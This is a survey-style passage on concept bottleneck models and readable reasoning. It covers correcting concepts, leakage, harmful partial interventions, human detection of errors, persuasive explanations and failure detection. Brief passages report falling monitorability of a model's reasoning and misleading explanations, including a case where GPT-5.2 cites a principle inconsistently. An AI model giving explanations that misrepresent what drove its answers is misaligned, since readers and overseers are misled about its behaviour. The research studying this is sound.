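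How much the answer depends on the reasoning matters when someone reads the reasoning to judge the answer. An error in the text is more likely to carry through to the answer on a hard problem than on an easy one, where the model often reaches the right answer anyway. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, or how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

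## Does correcting the text or concepts correct the prediction?

Intervening on a bottleneck can test whether the prediction responds sensibly to the stated content, or it can fix a wrong prediction. For example, lowering a giraffe's score for "long neck" to zero should make the label "giraffe" less likely. If the describer missed the neck in poor light and the system predicted "cow", raising the score should change the prediction to "giraffe".

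Even in a system that passes the test, correcting an error in the description may not correct the prediction. The predictor may respond to the corrected description of the neck as it should, but still output "cow" because the describer also missed the patches. A correction can also work in a system that fails the test. If the predictor ignores every word except "giraffe", typing "giraffe" into the caption will still produce the right label.

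Koh and colleagues point out that both uses concern the model's value for a concept, not the concept in the world. For example, swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a model's swelling score could then improve its arthritis grade, even though causing swelling in a patient wouldn't give them arthritis.

### Removing the evidence for a class

Losch and colleagues ran the test on their street-scene networks. They set all positive evidence for building concepts, such as roof and window, to zero and had the network label the images again. If the network uses these concepts to recognize buildings, it should now mislabel most building pixels. They did the same for cars, motorbikes and bicycles. The table gives the intersection-over-union for six classes, with the concept layer at block 4 or at the later pyramid layer.

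| Concepts removed | Building | Wall | Car | Truck | Motorbike | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 51.4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 63.2 | 74.1 |
| Block 4: building | 0.0 | 2.8 | 93.2 | 67.5 | 58.2 | 70.4 |
| Block 4: car | 90.4 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 59.6 | 71.6 |
| Block 4: motorbike | 91.2 | 47.6 | 93.5 | 80.1 | 8.9 | 72.0 |
| Block 4: bicycle | 91.1 | 49.3 | 93.7 | 81.0 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
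| Pyramid: building | 25.5 | 36.8 | 92.5 | 70.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 |
| Pyramid: car | 90.3 | 48.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 56.4 | 73.5 |
| Pyramid: motorbike | 90.8 | 50.3 | 93.2 | 70.9 | 22.4 | 73.0 |
| Pyramid: bicycle | 90.9 | 49.2 | 93.1 | 71.2 | 32.8 | 39.1 |

The targeted class always lost the most points, so both networks passed the test. The building score fell to zero at block 4 but only to 25.5 at the pyramid layer, so what remained in the concept layer there was still enough to identify some buildings.

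Removing building evidence at block 4 also lowered the score for walls, a separate class, from 51.4 to 2.8. One likely reason is that the concept list includes "wall" as a part of a building, so the edit removed evidence used to predict walls too.

How the score is calculated may explain much of the rest. In an example image, the block 4 network relabelled the building as wall, while the pyramid network relabelled it as sky. Suppose 100 pixels show a wall and the network labels 77 pixels as wall, 60 of them correctly. In total, 117 pixels either show wall or are labelled wall, so the score is 60/117, or 51 percent. If the network now also labels 2,000 building pixels as wall, the score drops to 60/2,117, or 2.8 percent, even though the network still labels the same 60 wall pixels correctly.

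Trucks and motorbikes fit this explanation. Removing bicycle concepts at block 4 took motorbikes from 63.2 to 11.6, but removing motorbike concepts hardly affected bicycles. That is what relabelling would produce if bicycles cover more of the images than motorbikes do, because a few extra pixels make little difference to a common class. Cars and trucks may behave in the same way. (The drop in trucks to about 71 in most of the pyramid rows is probably not a side effect. The table has one row of starting scores for two networks, and the pyramid network was probably worse at trucks to begin with.)

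Because of the side effects, an edit meant to correct one label can make another wrong. For example, deleting a falsely detected roof might change a wrong "building" label to "wall". Losch and colleagues suggest adding missing evidence to see whether a wrong label becomes right, but in their reported experiment they only remove evidence.

### Supplying the true concepts

Koh and colleagues measured how much correcting concepts improves predictions by using a simulated expert, a program that replaces the describer's concept values with the true values from the dataset. On knee X-rays, the program corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the root-mean-square error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

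The benefit of correcting concepts depended on how the model was trained. The independently trained model did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but had the lowest error once the program had corrected all ten concepts. Its predictor was the only one that had learned from true concept values. In a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight during training, supplying the true values slightly increased the error.

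Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less with a linear predictor, the easiest kind to follow, than with the three-layer one, although the two were about equally accurate before correction. They could not explain the difference.

On bird photographs, the program corrected concepts in groups, such as all the wing colours at once. It had to correct several groups to produce a large gain, partly because it chose them in random order. Corrections did not improve the joint model, which was the most accurate bottleneck without them. Its predictor receives raw scores with no fixed value for "present", so the team had to pick a high or low score from the training data. A joint model that passed on probabilities improved more with corrections, but its error rate before any correction was 22.4 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for the model that used raw scores.

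These results probably overstate what a person could achieve. The simulated expert never makes a mistake, and its "true" bird concepts are the usual attributes of the correct species, so each correction uses information about the correct answer. In the X-ray data, radiologists scored most of the concepts only for patients who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and researchers entered zero for everyone else, so a value above zero also reveals that the patient had arthritis.

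Corrections can make some predictions wrong even when they improve predictions on average. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program raised the scores of the concepts marked as present in each image.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong predictions repaired | Right predictions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Birds | 76.5% | 83.2% | 60.7% | 9.9% |

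On birds, the edits made about one correct prediction wrong for every two wrong predictions they corrected. In the paper's control, the program raised the same number of scores, but for shuffled concepts. Accuracy fell to 81.1 percent on ImageNet and 53.5 percent on birds, so the gains came from the meaning of the concepts, not just from higher scores.

### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

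Leakage weakens corrections because a correction replaces the whole score, including any information that a reader can't see. If the predictor distinguishes cats from dogs by the small gap between the scores for "fur" and "tail", someone who correctly sets both scores to 1 erases the only information that separated the two animals. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives this as the reason that corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy, since people supply only the information that the concept's name describes.

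Espinosa Zarlenga replies that corrections can work despite leakage if they leave the leaked information in place. Some models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. A correction swaps the list for "absent" with the list for "present", and both lists can carry other details of the image. These models are also trained with random corrections, so the predictor learns to handle them. He argues that leakage is harmless to correction if the bottleneck contains all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts, and if the information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the bottleneck.

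Those conditions turn out not to be enough. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average prediction error after the correction and R_∅ is the average error without any. A positive value means that true corrections made the predictions worse. They prove that this harm can be as large as one likes even if the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. The proof constructs such cases, so it doesn't show that they are common. In their experiments, harm was associated with incomplete concept lists.

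They also distinguish correcting every concept from correcting only some, which is what people are likely to do when a model has hundreds. Correcting only some can make the prediction worse even without leakage. Suppose a predictor grades a knee by averaging two scores, one for narrowing of the joint and one for bone spurs. The true scores are 3 and 1, so the right grade is 2. The describer gives 2 and 2, so its mistakes cancel out and the grade is still 2. If a radiologist corrects only the narrowing score, the grade rises to 2.5. It returns to 2 only if she also corrects the spur score.

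Training a model to predict well when every concept is correct reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts, but didn't reliably prevent corrections to only some of them from increasing the error. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Training with both objectives made harmful partial corrections substantially less common and reduced the harm they caused, while preserving accuracy. The models they study have unnamed units alongside the concepts, so they aren't strict bottlenecks.

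Rounding concept scores to yes or no limits leakage, but works less well when someone can correct only a few concepts. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with rounded concepts became highly accurate once the experimenters corrected a large share of the concepts, but they started far lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections. Models trained with a penalty on extra information in the concepts improved steadily with each group of concepts corrected.

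### Editing captions and answers

Bucher and colleagues give an early example of editing text in their image search system. The system had described a photograph of zebras, and they changed two of its answers so that the zebras became cows and their number went up by one. They show the new search results beside the old ones, but they don't measure how well such edits work in general. The example is closer to a test than a repair, since they weren't correcting mistakes in the original answers. It also suggests that people could refine a search by editing a photograph's description.

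Cagliyan and colleagues measured the effect of editing the text in their Caption Bottleneck Models. For each dataset, they took the test images from the 20 classes with the most errors. They added the top-ranked phrase for each image's true class to its caption and reran the same classifier.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |
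| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

They call this human intervention, but they chose each phrase by looking up the correct class. Someone who knew the class would not need to correct the caption. The procedure also doesn't check that the phrase is true of the photograph, so it might add "red crown" to the caption for a bird whose head is out of view.

The result is better evidence that the classifier responds to its text, although the way the phrases were chosen made even that partly expected. The phrases ranked highly because deleting them lowered the score for the class, so adding them should raise it. Even so, 44.5 percent of the bird predictions were still wrong after the edit, so the rest of the caption often outweighed the best phrase for the right species. It would also be useful to add phrases from a wrong class and count how many correct predictions change.

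### Finding the stage that failed

Replacing an intermediate description with a verified one can show which part of a system is at fault. If the final answer becomes correct, the fault was in producing the description. This test, using human-written text, indicated that the component that produces descriptions was the weak part of Bucher and colleagues' image classifier.

*What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (Xu, Li and Ma, 2026) applies this method to two descriptions at once. The task gives a model 16 images. One is a codebook, or schema, that assigns a two-letter code to each of five colours and five head shapes. Another shows two characters holding different objects, and the other 14 are distractions. The model must find the two characters by the objects they hold, identify their colours and head shapes, look up the codes and give both code names in the right order.

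They tested each of 72 puzzles four ways, adding a correct transcript of the codebook, a correct description of the two characters, both, or neither. The description reads like "The character holding the cup is blue and has a triangle head", so the model still has to look up the codes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, ignoring formatting mistakes.

| Model | Images only | With codebook text | With character text | With both |
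|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.9 | 58.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.6 | 52.8 | 98.6 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25.0 | 27.8 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.3 | 98.1 | 100 |

Describing the characters raised accuracy by 52.3 points, while transcribing the whole codebook raised it by 0.5. When scoring also required the right format, describing the characters raised accuracy by 54.6 points, while transcribing the codebook lowered it by 6.0, mostly because of formatting mistakes.

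Both descriptions need to be tested together because a model that misread both the codebook and the characters would still answer wrongly if only the codebook were corrected, which would hide the codebook error. Once the models had the character text, adding the codebook text gained only another 1.9 points, so they could already read the codebook from its image. Xu and colleagues also asked the models directly for the two characters' colours and head shapes, and the models got the complete answer right only 49.1 percent of the time.

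The study identifies the stage that failed but not the exact step. Supplying the character text corrects errors from several steps at once, including finding the objects, recognising their colours and shapes, and keeping the characters in order. The text also comes just before the question, where it may be easier for a model to use than the same facts in an image. The images stay in the prompt, so this system isn't a semantic bottleneck. The method would give clearer results in a strict bottleneck, because the predictor could use only the substituted text.

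### What must a person know to make a useful correction?

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested real people rather than a simulated expert who knows the true value of every concept. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model, and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with help from one. All the dermatology participants and some of the blackjack players could change a concept's score with a slider and see the suggested answer update.

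Access to the concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Seeing the concepts without being able to change them had a similar effect on accuracy. Only seven of the 12 dermatology participants and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them. Only 14 of the 93 changes in the skin study altered the model's suggested label, and only 29 of the 243 in blackjack did. Furby and colleagues classed most of the blackjack changes as adjustments, which include moving a slider back and forth to see what would happen, rather than as corrections of errors.

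Koh and colleagues recommend correcting concepts when they are easier to recognise than the label. Blackjack should suit this well, because anyone can add up the cards but choosing the best move takes skill. In dermatology, a person may be no surer of a concept than of the diagnosis, so their corrections may be wrong. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that the more a model's predictions depend on its concept values, as intended, the more it benefits from correct edits and the more it is harmed by wrong ones.

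A person with limited time also has to know which concepts are worth checking. *Measuring What Matters* represents this limit as a budget, the number of concepts someone can correct for each case, and notes that the benefit depends on which concepts and cases they are asked to check. Koh and colleagues' X-ray model improved a lot after two corrections because the program had already identified the most helpful concepts to correct.

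Finally, the person has to use each concept the way the training labels did. The bird labels describe the species, so someone who sets "black wings" to zero because they can't see the wings gives the predictor evidence for another species.

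## Can someone who reads the bottleneck tell that a prediction is wrong?

A reader who doesn't know the true concepts can't correct a prediction, but can still reject it given a good reason to doubt it. The bottleneck text can give such a reason by misdescribing the input, as when a caption calls a giraffe a cow, or by being accurate but too vague to support the right label, as with "an animal beside a tree".

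The reader usually needs the photograph to notice that a text is false. Without it, they can catch only false texts that contradict themselves or describe something odd, such as a car in a kitchen. They can sometimes tell without the photograph that a text has too little detail, if they know which details the labels require.

The prediction can also be wrong when the text is correct. Suppose the describer correctly reports a tall animal with a long neck and brown patches, but the predictor outputs "cow". Someone who sees only the photograph and the text will expect "giraffe" and find nothing wrong. They would notice the mistake if they also saw the prediction, but then they could reject "cow" without reading the text.

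### The 2018 test

Bucher and colleagues tested whether readers could predict the system's mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. Readers saw each photograph with its generated caption and ten questions and answers. For each of the 80 possible labels, they marked whether the text wrongly left out the object, wrongly included it, or was right. The team compared these marks with the system's actual mistakes, which were 614 missed labels and 588 false ones.

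They also trained a program to do the same job, with a separate linear classifier for each label. Each classifier received image features and the text encoder's output for the caption and answers.

In the table, recall is the share of actual errors that readers or the program flagged, and precision is the share of flags that were right.

| Who flagged | Type of error | Actual errors | Flags | Correct flags | Recall | Precision |
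|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Missed labels | 614 | 379 | 308 | 50% | 81% |
| Readers | False labels | 588 | 485 | 213 | 36% | 44% |
| Readers | Both | 1,202 | 864 | 521 | 43% | 60% |
| Program | Missed labels | 614 | 490 | 250 | 41% | 51% |
| Program | False labels | 588 | 530 | 180 | 31% | 34% |
| Program | Both | 1,202 | 1,020 | 430 | 36% | 42% |

Bucher and colleagues write that readers identified half of the failures with a precision of about 60 percent. The first figure is right only for missed labels, and the second averages two very different figures. They also write that the program detected about 41 percent of false positives with about 51 percent precision, but in their table those figures are for missed labels, and the program did worse on false positives.

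Even so, the flags were far better than chance. The system got 1.5 percent of its 80,000 decisions wrong, so flags placed at random would have been right 1.5 percent of the time.

Readers probably did better on missed labels because the predictor is unlikely to output "horse" when the text never mentions one. When the text mentions a horse that isn't there, the predictor may still not output "horse", and the reader's flag would then be a false alarm.

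The counts don't show why readers failed to flag the other 681 errors. Readers may have overlooked a fault in the text, or the text may have had none. For example, a predictor might output "oven" because the caption mentions a kitchen, and a reader would have no reason to call that caption wrong.

### What rejection gained

Bucher and colleagues then measured the system's mean average precision after withholding the suspect predictions. They tried rejecting only the suspect labels and rejecting every photograph that had one. For comparison, they used a threshold on the system's confidence in each label, set to reject the same share as the program.

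| What decided | Score after rejecting labels | Labels kept | Score after rejecting images | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 54.3 | 100% | 54.3 | 100% |
| Readers | 84.2 | 96% | 86.1 | 53% |
| Program | 79.8 | 93% | 81.7 | 49% |
| Confidence threshold | 66.1 | 93% | 73.5 | 49% |

Rejecting 4 percent of the labels can raise average precision by 30 points because a single low-ranked positive example can lower the score a lot. Suppose two of 1,000 photographs contain a giraffe, and the system ranks them first and 500th. The average precision for "giraffe" is the mean of 1/1 and 2/500, or about 0.50. If a reader rejects the decision about the second giraffe and that photograph is dropped from the ranking, the score rises to 1, although the system is no better at finding giraffes.

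The reported shares of labels rejected, 4 percent for readers and 7 percent for the program, are hard to reconcile with the number of flags. Readers flagged 864 of 80,000 decisions, or 1.1 percent, and the program flagged 1,020, or 1.3 percent. Averaging over the labels doesn't change these percentages, because every label applies to the same 1,000 photographs. The figures for images are more plausible, since readers rejected 470 photographs, or one for every 1.8 flags. Bucher and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy in the label figures, so it is unclear exactly which decisions they removed to reach 84.2.

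For the readers, rejecting whole images raised the score by only 1.9 points more than rejecting labels did, but it discarded nearly half of the photographs.

### What the test could not separate

The readers in this test could see the photographs, and people recognise everyday objects much better than the 2018 describer did. They compared what they saw with what the system had written. The text gave them a rough idea of the system's predictions, which a list of the predicted labels would have shown exactly. Someone with the photographs and that list, but no text, might have caught most of the 1,202 errors.

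The program's result has a similar problem, because the program may have found most of the errors from the image features and hardly used the text. Adding those features to the text had already made the system better at labelling, so they contain information that the text lost.

Bucher and colleagues could have settled much of this by training the program on the text alone and on the image features alone. For the readers, three other conditions would have helped:

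- The photograph and the predicted labels, without the text. If readers caught as many errors this way, the text added nothing to their judgement.
- The text and the predicted labels, without the photograph. This would show what the text reveals to someone who can't check the input.
- The photograph with a justification written after the prediction. If this worked as well, the benefit would not come from having a bottleneck.

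The paper also gives neither the number of readers nor how often they agreed with each other.

The test does show that the text and the prediction tended to be wrong together. One would expect this if the prediction depended on the text, but it could also happen if the text were a justification written by a system that had misread the photograph.

### Readers with and without the concepts

More recent work includes some of these controls. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Some had no help, some saw the model's label, some saw the label with six concepts, and some could also switch the concepts on and off and see whether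 the label changed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Bogani and colleagues report the 60 percent in the last column. The other figures in that column are estimates calculated from the two columns before it, and rounding could make them wrong by four or five points.

| What participants saw | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
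|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Label and editable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

People who saw the concepts did only slightly better than the 80 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's label. On both tasks, they were more accurate than people with no help, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label.

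On birds, people did better with the model's help than alone because they accepted its correct labels. When the model was wrong, they seem to have done worse with its help than without it, although the differences were not statistically significant. On emails, seeing the concepts helped people resist wrong labels. When the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, against 55 percent for those who saw only the label, a difference that was just barely statistically significant.

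People noticed some false concepts, but not reliably. In the bird experiment, they switched 33 percent of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5 percent of those it had right. For emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are open to interpretation, they switched 22 percent of the wrong concepts and 9 percent of the right ones.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86 percent on birds overall and to 65 percent on the birds the model got wrong. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to use the controls may have been more motivated. They doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference on emails.

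A false concept may also make people doubt a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the bird data, when people couldn't edit the concepts, each additional false concept lowered their odds of accepting a correct label by 28 percent. The estimate is very uncertain and compatible with no effect.

In the skin-disease experiment by Furby and colleagues, the model labeled about 70 percent of the images correctly. Participants agreed with its label 82 percent of the time when they left its concepts unchanged. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original label 66 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that changing concepts brought people's trust closer to the model's accuracy. But participants chose when to change concepts, and they may have done so when they already doubted the label.

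*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. In its study, 32 people judged whether three systems had correctly identified defects in product photographs. The paper counts an explanation as misleading if a person found it helpful but misjudged whether the prediction was right. The concept bottleneck had the lowest rate of misleading explanations, at 3.1 percent. This rate depends partly on how often each system is wrong, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

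### Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones

Readers are not equally likely to notice false text and text that leaves something out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people a photograph, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. They had altered most of the reasoning texts by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Each person read one text and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

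| Reasoning text | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step removed | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers who missed the error in an altered text gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for unaltered texts, while those who noticed it gave 1.99. Readers reported errors 40.5 percent of the time when the text used confident wording such as "definitely", compared with 50.4 percent for wording such as "might".

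The question may have made omissions seem harder to notice than they are. A text can leave out a step without containing a factual or logical error, so a reader could notice the gap and still answer "no". Park and colleagues also suggest that readers may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to mention.

In the 2018 test, readers did better on missed labels than on false ones. They had the photograph and a list of 80 possible objects, so they could check the text for each object. Park and colleagues' readers had no such list. Without one, a reader has to work out what the text should contain before noticing that something is missing.

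This matters because omissions were the most frequent type of error when Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine ordinary reasoning texts from six models.

### Readable reasoning can also persuade

Text that helps people recognise a right answer can also help convince them of a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources and inconsistencies within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. The result for inconsistencies fits Park and colleagues' finding that readers often notice contradictions.

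*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures how often answers that people judge correct are wrong. The model it tested was right half the time. People who read the model's full reasoning judged 64.5 percent of its answers correct, and 41.9 percent of those were wrong. They therefore accepted about 75 percent of the right answers and 54 percent of the wrong ones. People given a summary of the reasoning accepted about 66 percent of the right answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones. The reasoning helped people somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

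People may be better at noticing wrong predictions when they can easily check the text against another source. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could click to reveal two passages of evidence before accepting or declining a model's verdict. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. For an image bottleneck, the equivalent is to show the photograph beside the caption.

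None of the language models in these studies had to answer from the readable text alone. Requiring them to do so would ensure that an error in the text could affect the answer, but it wouldn't make the error easier to see.

### Does predicting a model's behaviour show what caused it?

A reader might also use an explanation to predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. An observer predicts the model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two features, such as age. Five other language models acted as observers and made predictions both with and without the explanation.

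The measure is called normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the observers' accuracy with and without the explanation. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30 percent.

Explanations made observers more accurate at predicting every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with a normalized gain of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. But about 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

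The gain isn't evidence that the answer depended on the explanation, although Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure of faithfulness. The models sometimes answered before explaining, so those explanations couldn't have affected the answers. Also, nobody edited an explanation to see whether the answer would change.

In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These borrowed explanations can't have caused the original answer, but they provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain from the models' own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with borrowed ones.

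Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but the same internal state could produce both the answer and the explanation without either causing the other.

The observers were also programs, and people may read an explanation differently. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) points out that people may infer links between steps that the model didn't use and miss links that it did.

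Predicting a model's answer is also a different task from judging whether that answer is right. An observer who learns that a heart disease model gives great weight to age can predict its diagnosis for an older patient. To tell whether the diagnosis is wrong, the observer needs to know something about heart disease or the patient that the model got wrong or left out.

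## Can a program give the warning, and does it beat the model's own confidence?

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions and 100 of them are wrong, an error rate of 10 percent. A program flags 80 predictions as suspect, and 50 of those are wrong. If the system withholds all 80, it keeps 920 predictions with 50 errors, so the error rate falls to 50/920, or 5.4 percent. It also loses 30 correct predictions. Withholding 80 at random would have left the error rate at about 10 percent, and a program whose 80 flags were all correct would have lowered it to 20/920, or 2.2 percent.

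This practice is called selective prediction. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a withheld case can be passed to a human expert or a stronger model, or someone can collect more data. Coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, here 92 percent, and selective accuracy is the share of kept predictions that are right, here 94.6 percent. A system can usually raise its selective accuracy by lowering its coverage, so neither number is very informative alone.

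The fall from 10 to 5.4 percent doesn't show that a readable intermediate state helped, because most classifiers already produce a confidence score, such as the probability of the label they chose. A fair comparison is to withhold the 80 predictions with the lowest confidence. If 55 of those are wrong, the error rate falls to 45/920, or 4.9 percent, and the readable warning is worse than the confidence score. Bucher and colleagues' 2018 program passed this test, but perhaps only because it also received image features.

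### Confidence from concept scores

Losch and colleagues estimated confidence from the concept scores in their street-scene network, using the version with 70 concepts at the pyramid layer. For each class, they trained a small network to predict from the concept scores whether that class was present at a pixel. They trained it only on pixels that the street-scene network had labelled correctly, so it learned which concept scores are typical of the class. When the street-scene network labels a pixel "person", the output of the small network for persons is used as the confidence.

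The street-scene network labeled 94.7 percent of pixels correctly. Keeping only the pixels with the highest confidence raised accuracy to 99 percent while covering 76.3 percent of all pixels. This implies that the network had mislabeled about one in five of the withheld pixels.

The ordinary score in this test, the gap between the network's two highest class probabilities, ranked the errors slightly better than the concept scores did. The closest result also came from small networks with a hidden layer of 350 units, so a reader can see which concept scores went into a confidence estimate but can't easily follow how the network combined them. Confidence estimates were more accurate for classes that had their own concepts on the list.

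*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) points out that withholding predictions for single pixels produces fragmented maps that people may find impractical to review, while withholding them for whole images discards good predictions along with bad ones. Pixel accuracy can also mislead, because a distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that a system could miss one and still label 99 percent of pixels correctly.

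### What the concepts add when the warning is no better

Losch and colleagues also grouped pixels with similar concept scores and looked at the groups made up mostly of errors. They found three patterns:

- Misread features. The network labelled construction beacons as persons with more than 90 percent confidence. The score for skin was over four standard deviations above its average, probably because of the beacons' colour.
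- Conflicting evidence. The network labelled a person standing between cars as a car, with 99 percent confidence. The concept layer held clear evidence of a person, but stronger evidence of a car from the surroundings.
- Missing evidence. The network labelled a person in a doorway as a building. The detectors for legs, feet and torso hardly responded, although the legs were plainly visible.

The model's own confidence was high in most of the printed examples, so it would not have given a warning for those. Its confidence was only 11 percent for one pixel from the doorway group, but about 99 percent for two others.

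It is less clear whether someone could have caught these errors from the concepts alone, because Losch and colleagues used the correct labels to find the patterns. Someone without the labels might notice that a pixel has evidence for both a person and a car. The beacons would be harder to catch, since high scores for skin and feet look like good evidence of a person, and only the photograph shows otherwise.

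The patterns may also be less general than they seem. On average, each group of errors for persons, cars and bicycles came from fewer than 1.5 images, so many groups are probably patches of neighbouring pixels in a single photograph. The beacon group had 41 pixels from three images.

Still, the concepts can help an engineer find a repair, which a low confidence score can't. For the beacons, the engineer might retrain the skin detector or add concepts for signs, since the list of 70 has none. For the doorway, the engineer would look earlier in the network for where it lost the information about the legs. Losch and colleagues suggest building simple fail-safe rules from such patterns, but they don't test any.

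### Confidence from the ranking of concepts

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, tried to catch errors that a model makes with high confidence. Their method is called ORCA, for Ordinal Ranking of Concept Activation. It uses CLIP and needs no training:

1. Each class gets a list of K concepts written by a language model, such as "humps on back" for a camel. K is between 10 and 25.
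2. CLIP scores the image against every concept of every class.
3. ORCA keeps the K concepts with the highest scores.
4. The class with the most concepts among them is the prediction, and its share of them is the confidence.

With ten concepts per class, an image is labeled "giraffe" with a confidence of 0.9 if nine of its top ten concepts are giraffe concepts. If four are for giraffes, three for zebras and three for cows, the label is still "giraffe", but the confidence is 0.4.

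A second version gives higher places more weight. The weight of place i is

wᵢ = log(1 + rᵢ) / Σⱼ log(1 + rⱼ)

where r is K for first place and falls to 1 for last. With three places, the weights are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If giraffe concepts come first and third and a zebra concept second, the confidence is 0.65. If the zebra concept comes first, it is 0.56, whereas simple counting gives 0.67 both times.

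The table compares the weighted version with two scores based on CLIP's highest class probability. The ordinary score compares the image with class names, and the averaged score uses the mean of each class's concept scores. "Ranking" is the chance, in percent, that a right prediction gets higher confidence than a wrong one. "Errors kept" is the share of wrong predictions that are also kept when the threshold keeps 95 percent of the right ones, so lower is better. EuroSAT and RESISC45 are sets of satellite and aerial images.

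| Dataset | Ranking, ordinary | Ranking, averaged | Ranking, ORCA | Errors kept, ordinary | Errors kept, averaged | Errors kept, ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 79.4 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| EuroSAT | 76.4 | 73.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 71.3 |
| RESISC45 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 76.5 |

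ORCA beat the ordinary score on every dataset, but it improved the ranking of errors by at most 2.3 points. It reduced the share of errors kept by 1.2 to 9.0 points. The improvements that Nguyen and colleagues highlight, 3.7 points on ImageNet and 9 on EuroSAT, come from different versions of the method. The 3.7-point improvement came from simple counting, which kept 86.3 percent of the errors on RESISC45, more than the ordinary score did. With an older image network, ResNet-101, the weighted version ranked errors slightly worse than the ordinary score on both CIFAR datasets.

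Each method's warnings were also judged against its own mistakes, because ORCA chooses its own labels. On EuroSAT, ORCA was right 50.0 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for CLIP with class names. ORCA also had some help, since the team picked the most distinctive concepts by hand for two datasets and used images sorted by class to choose them for the others.

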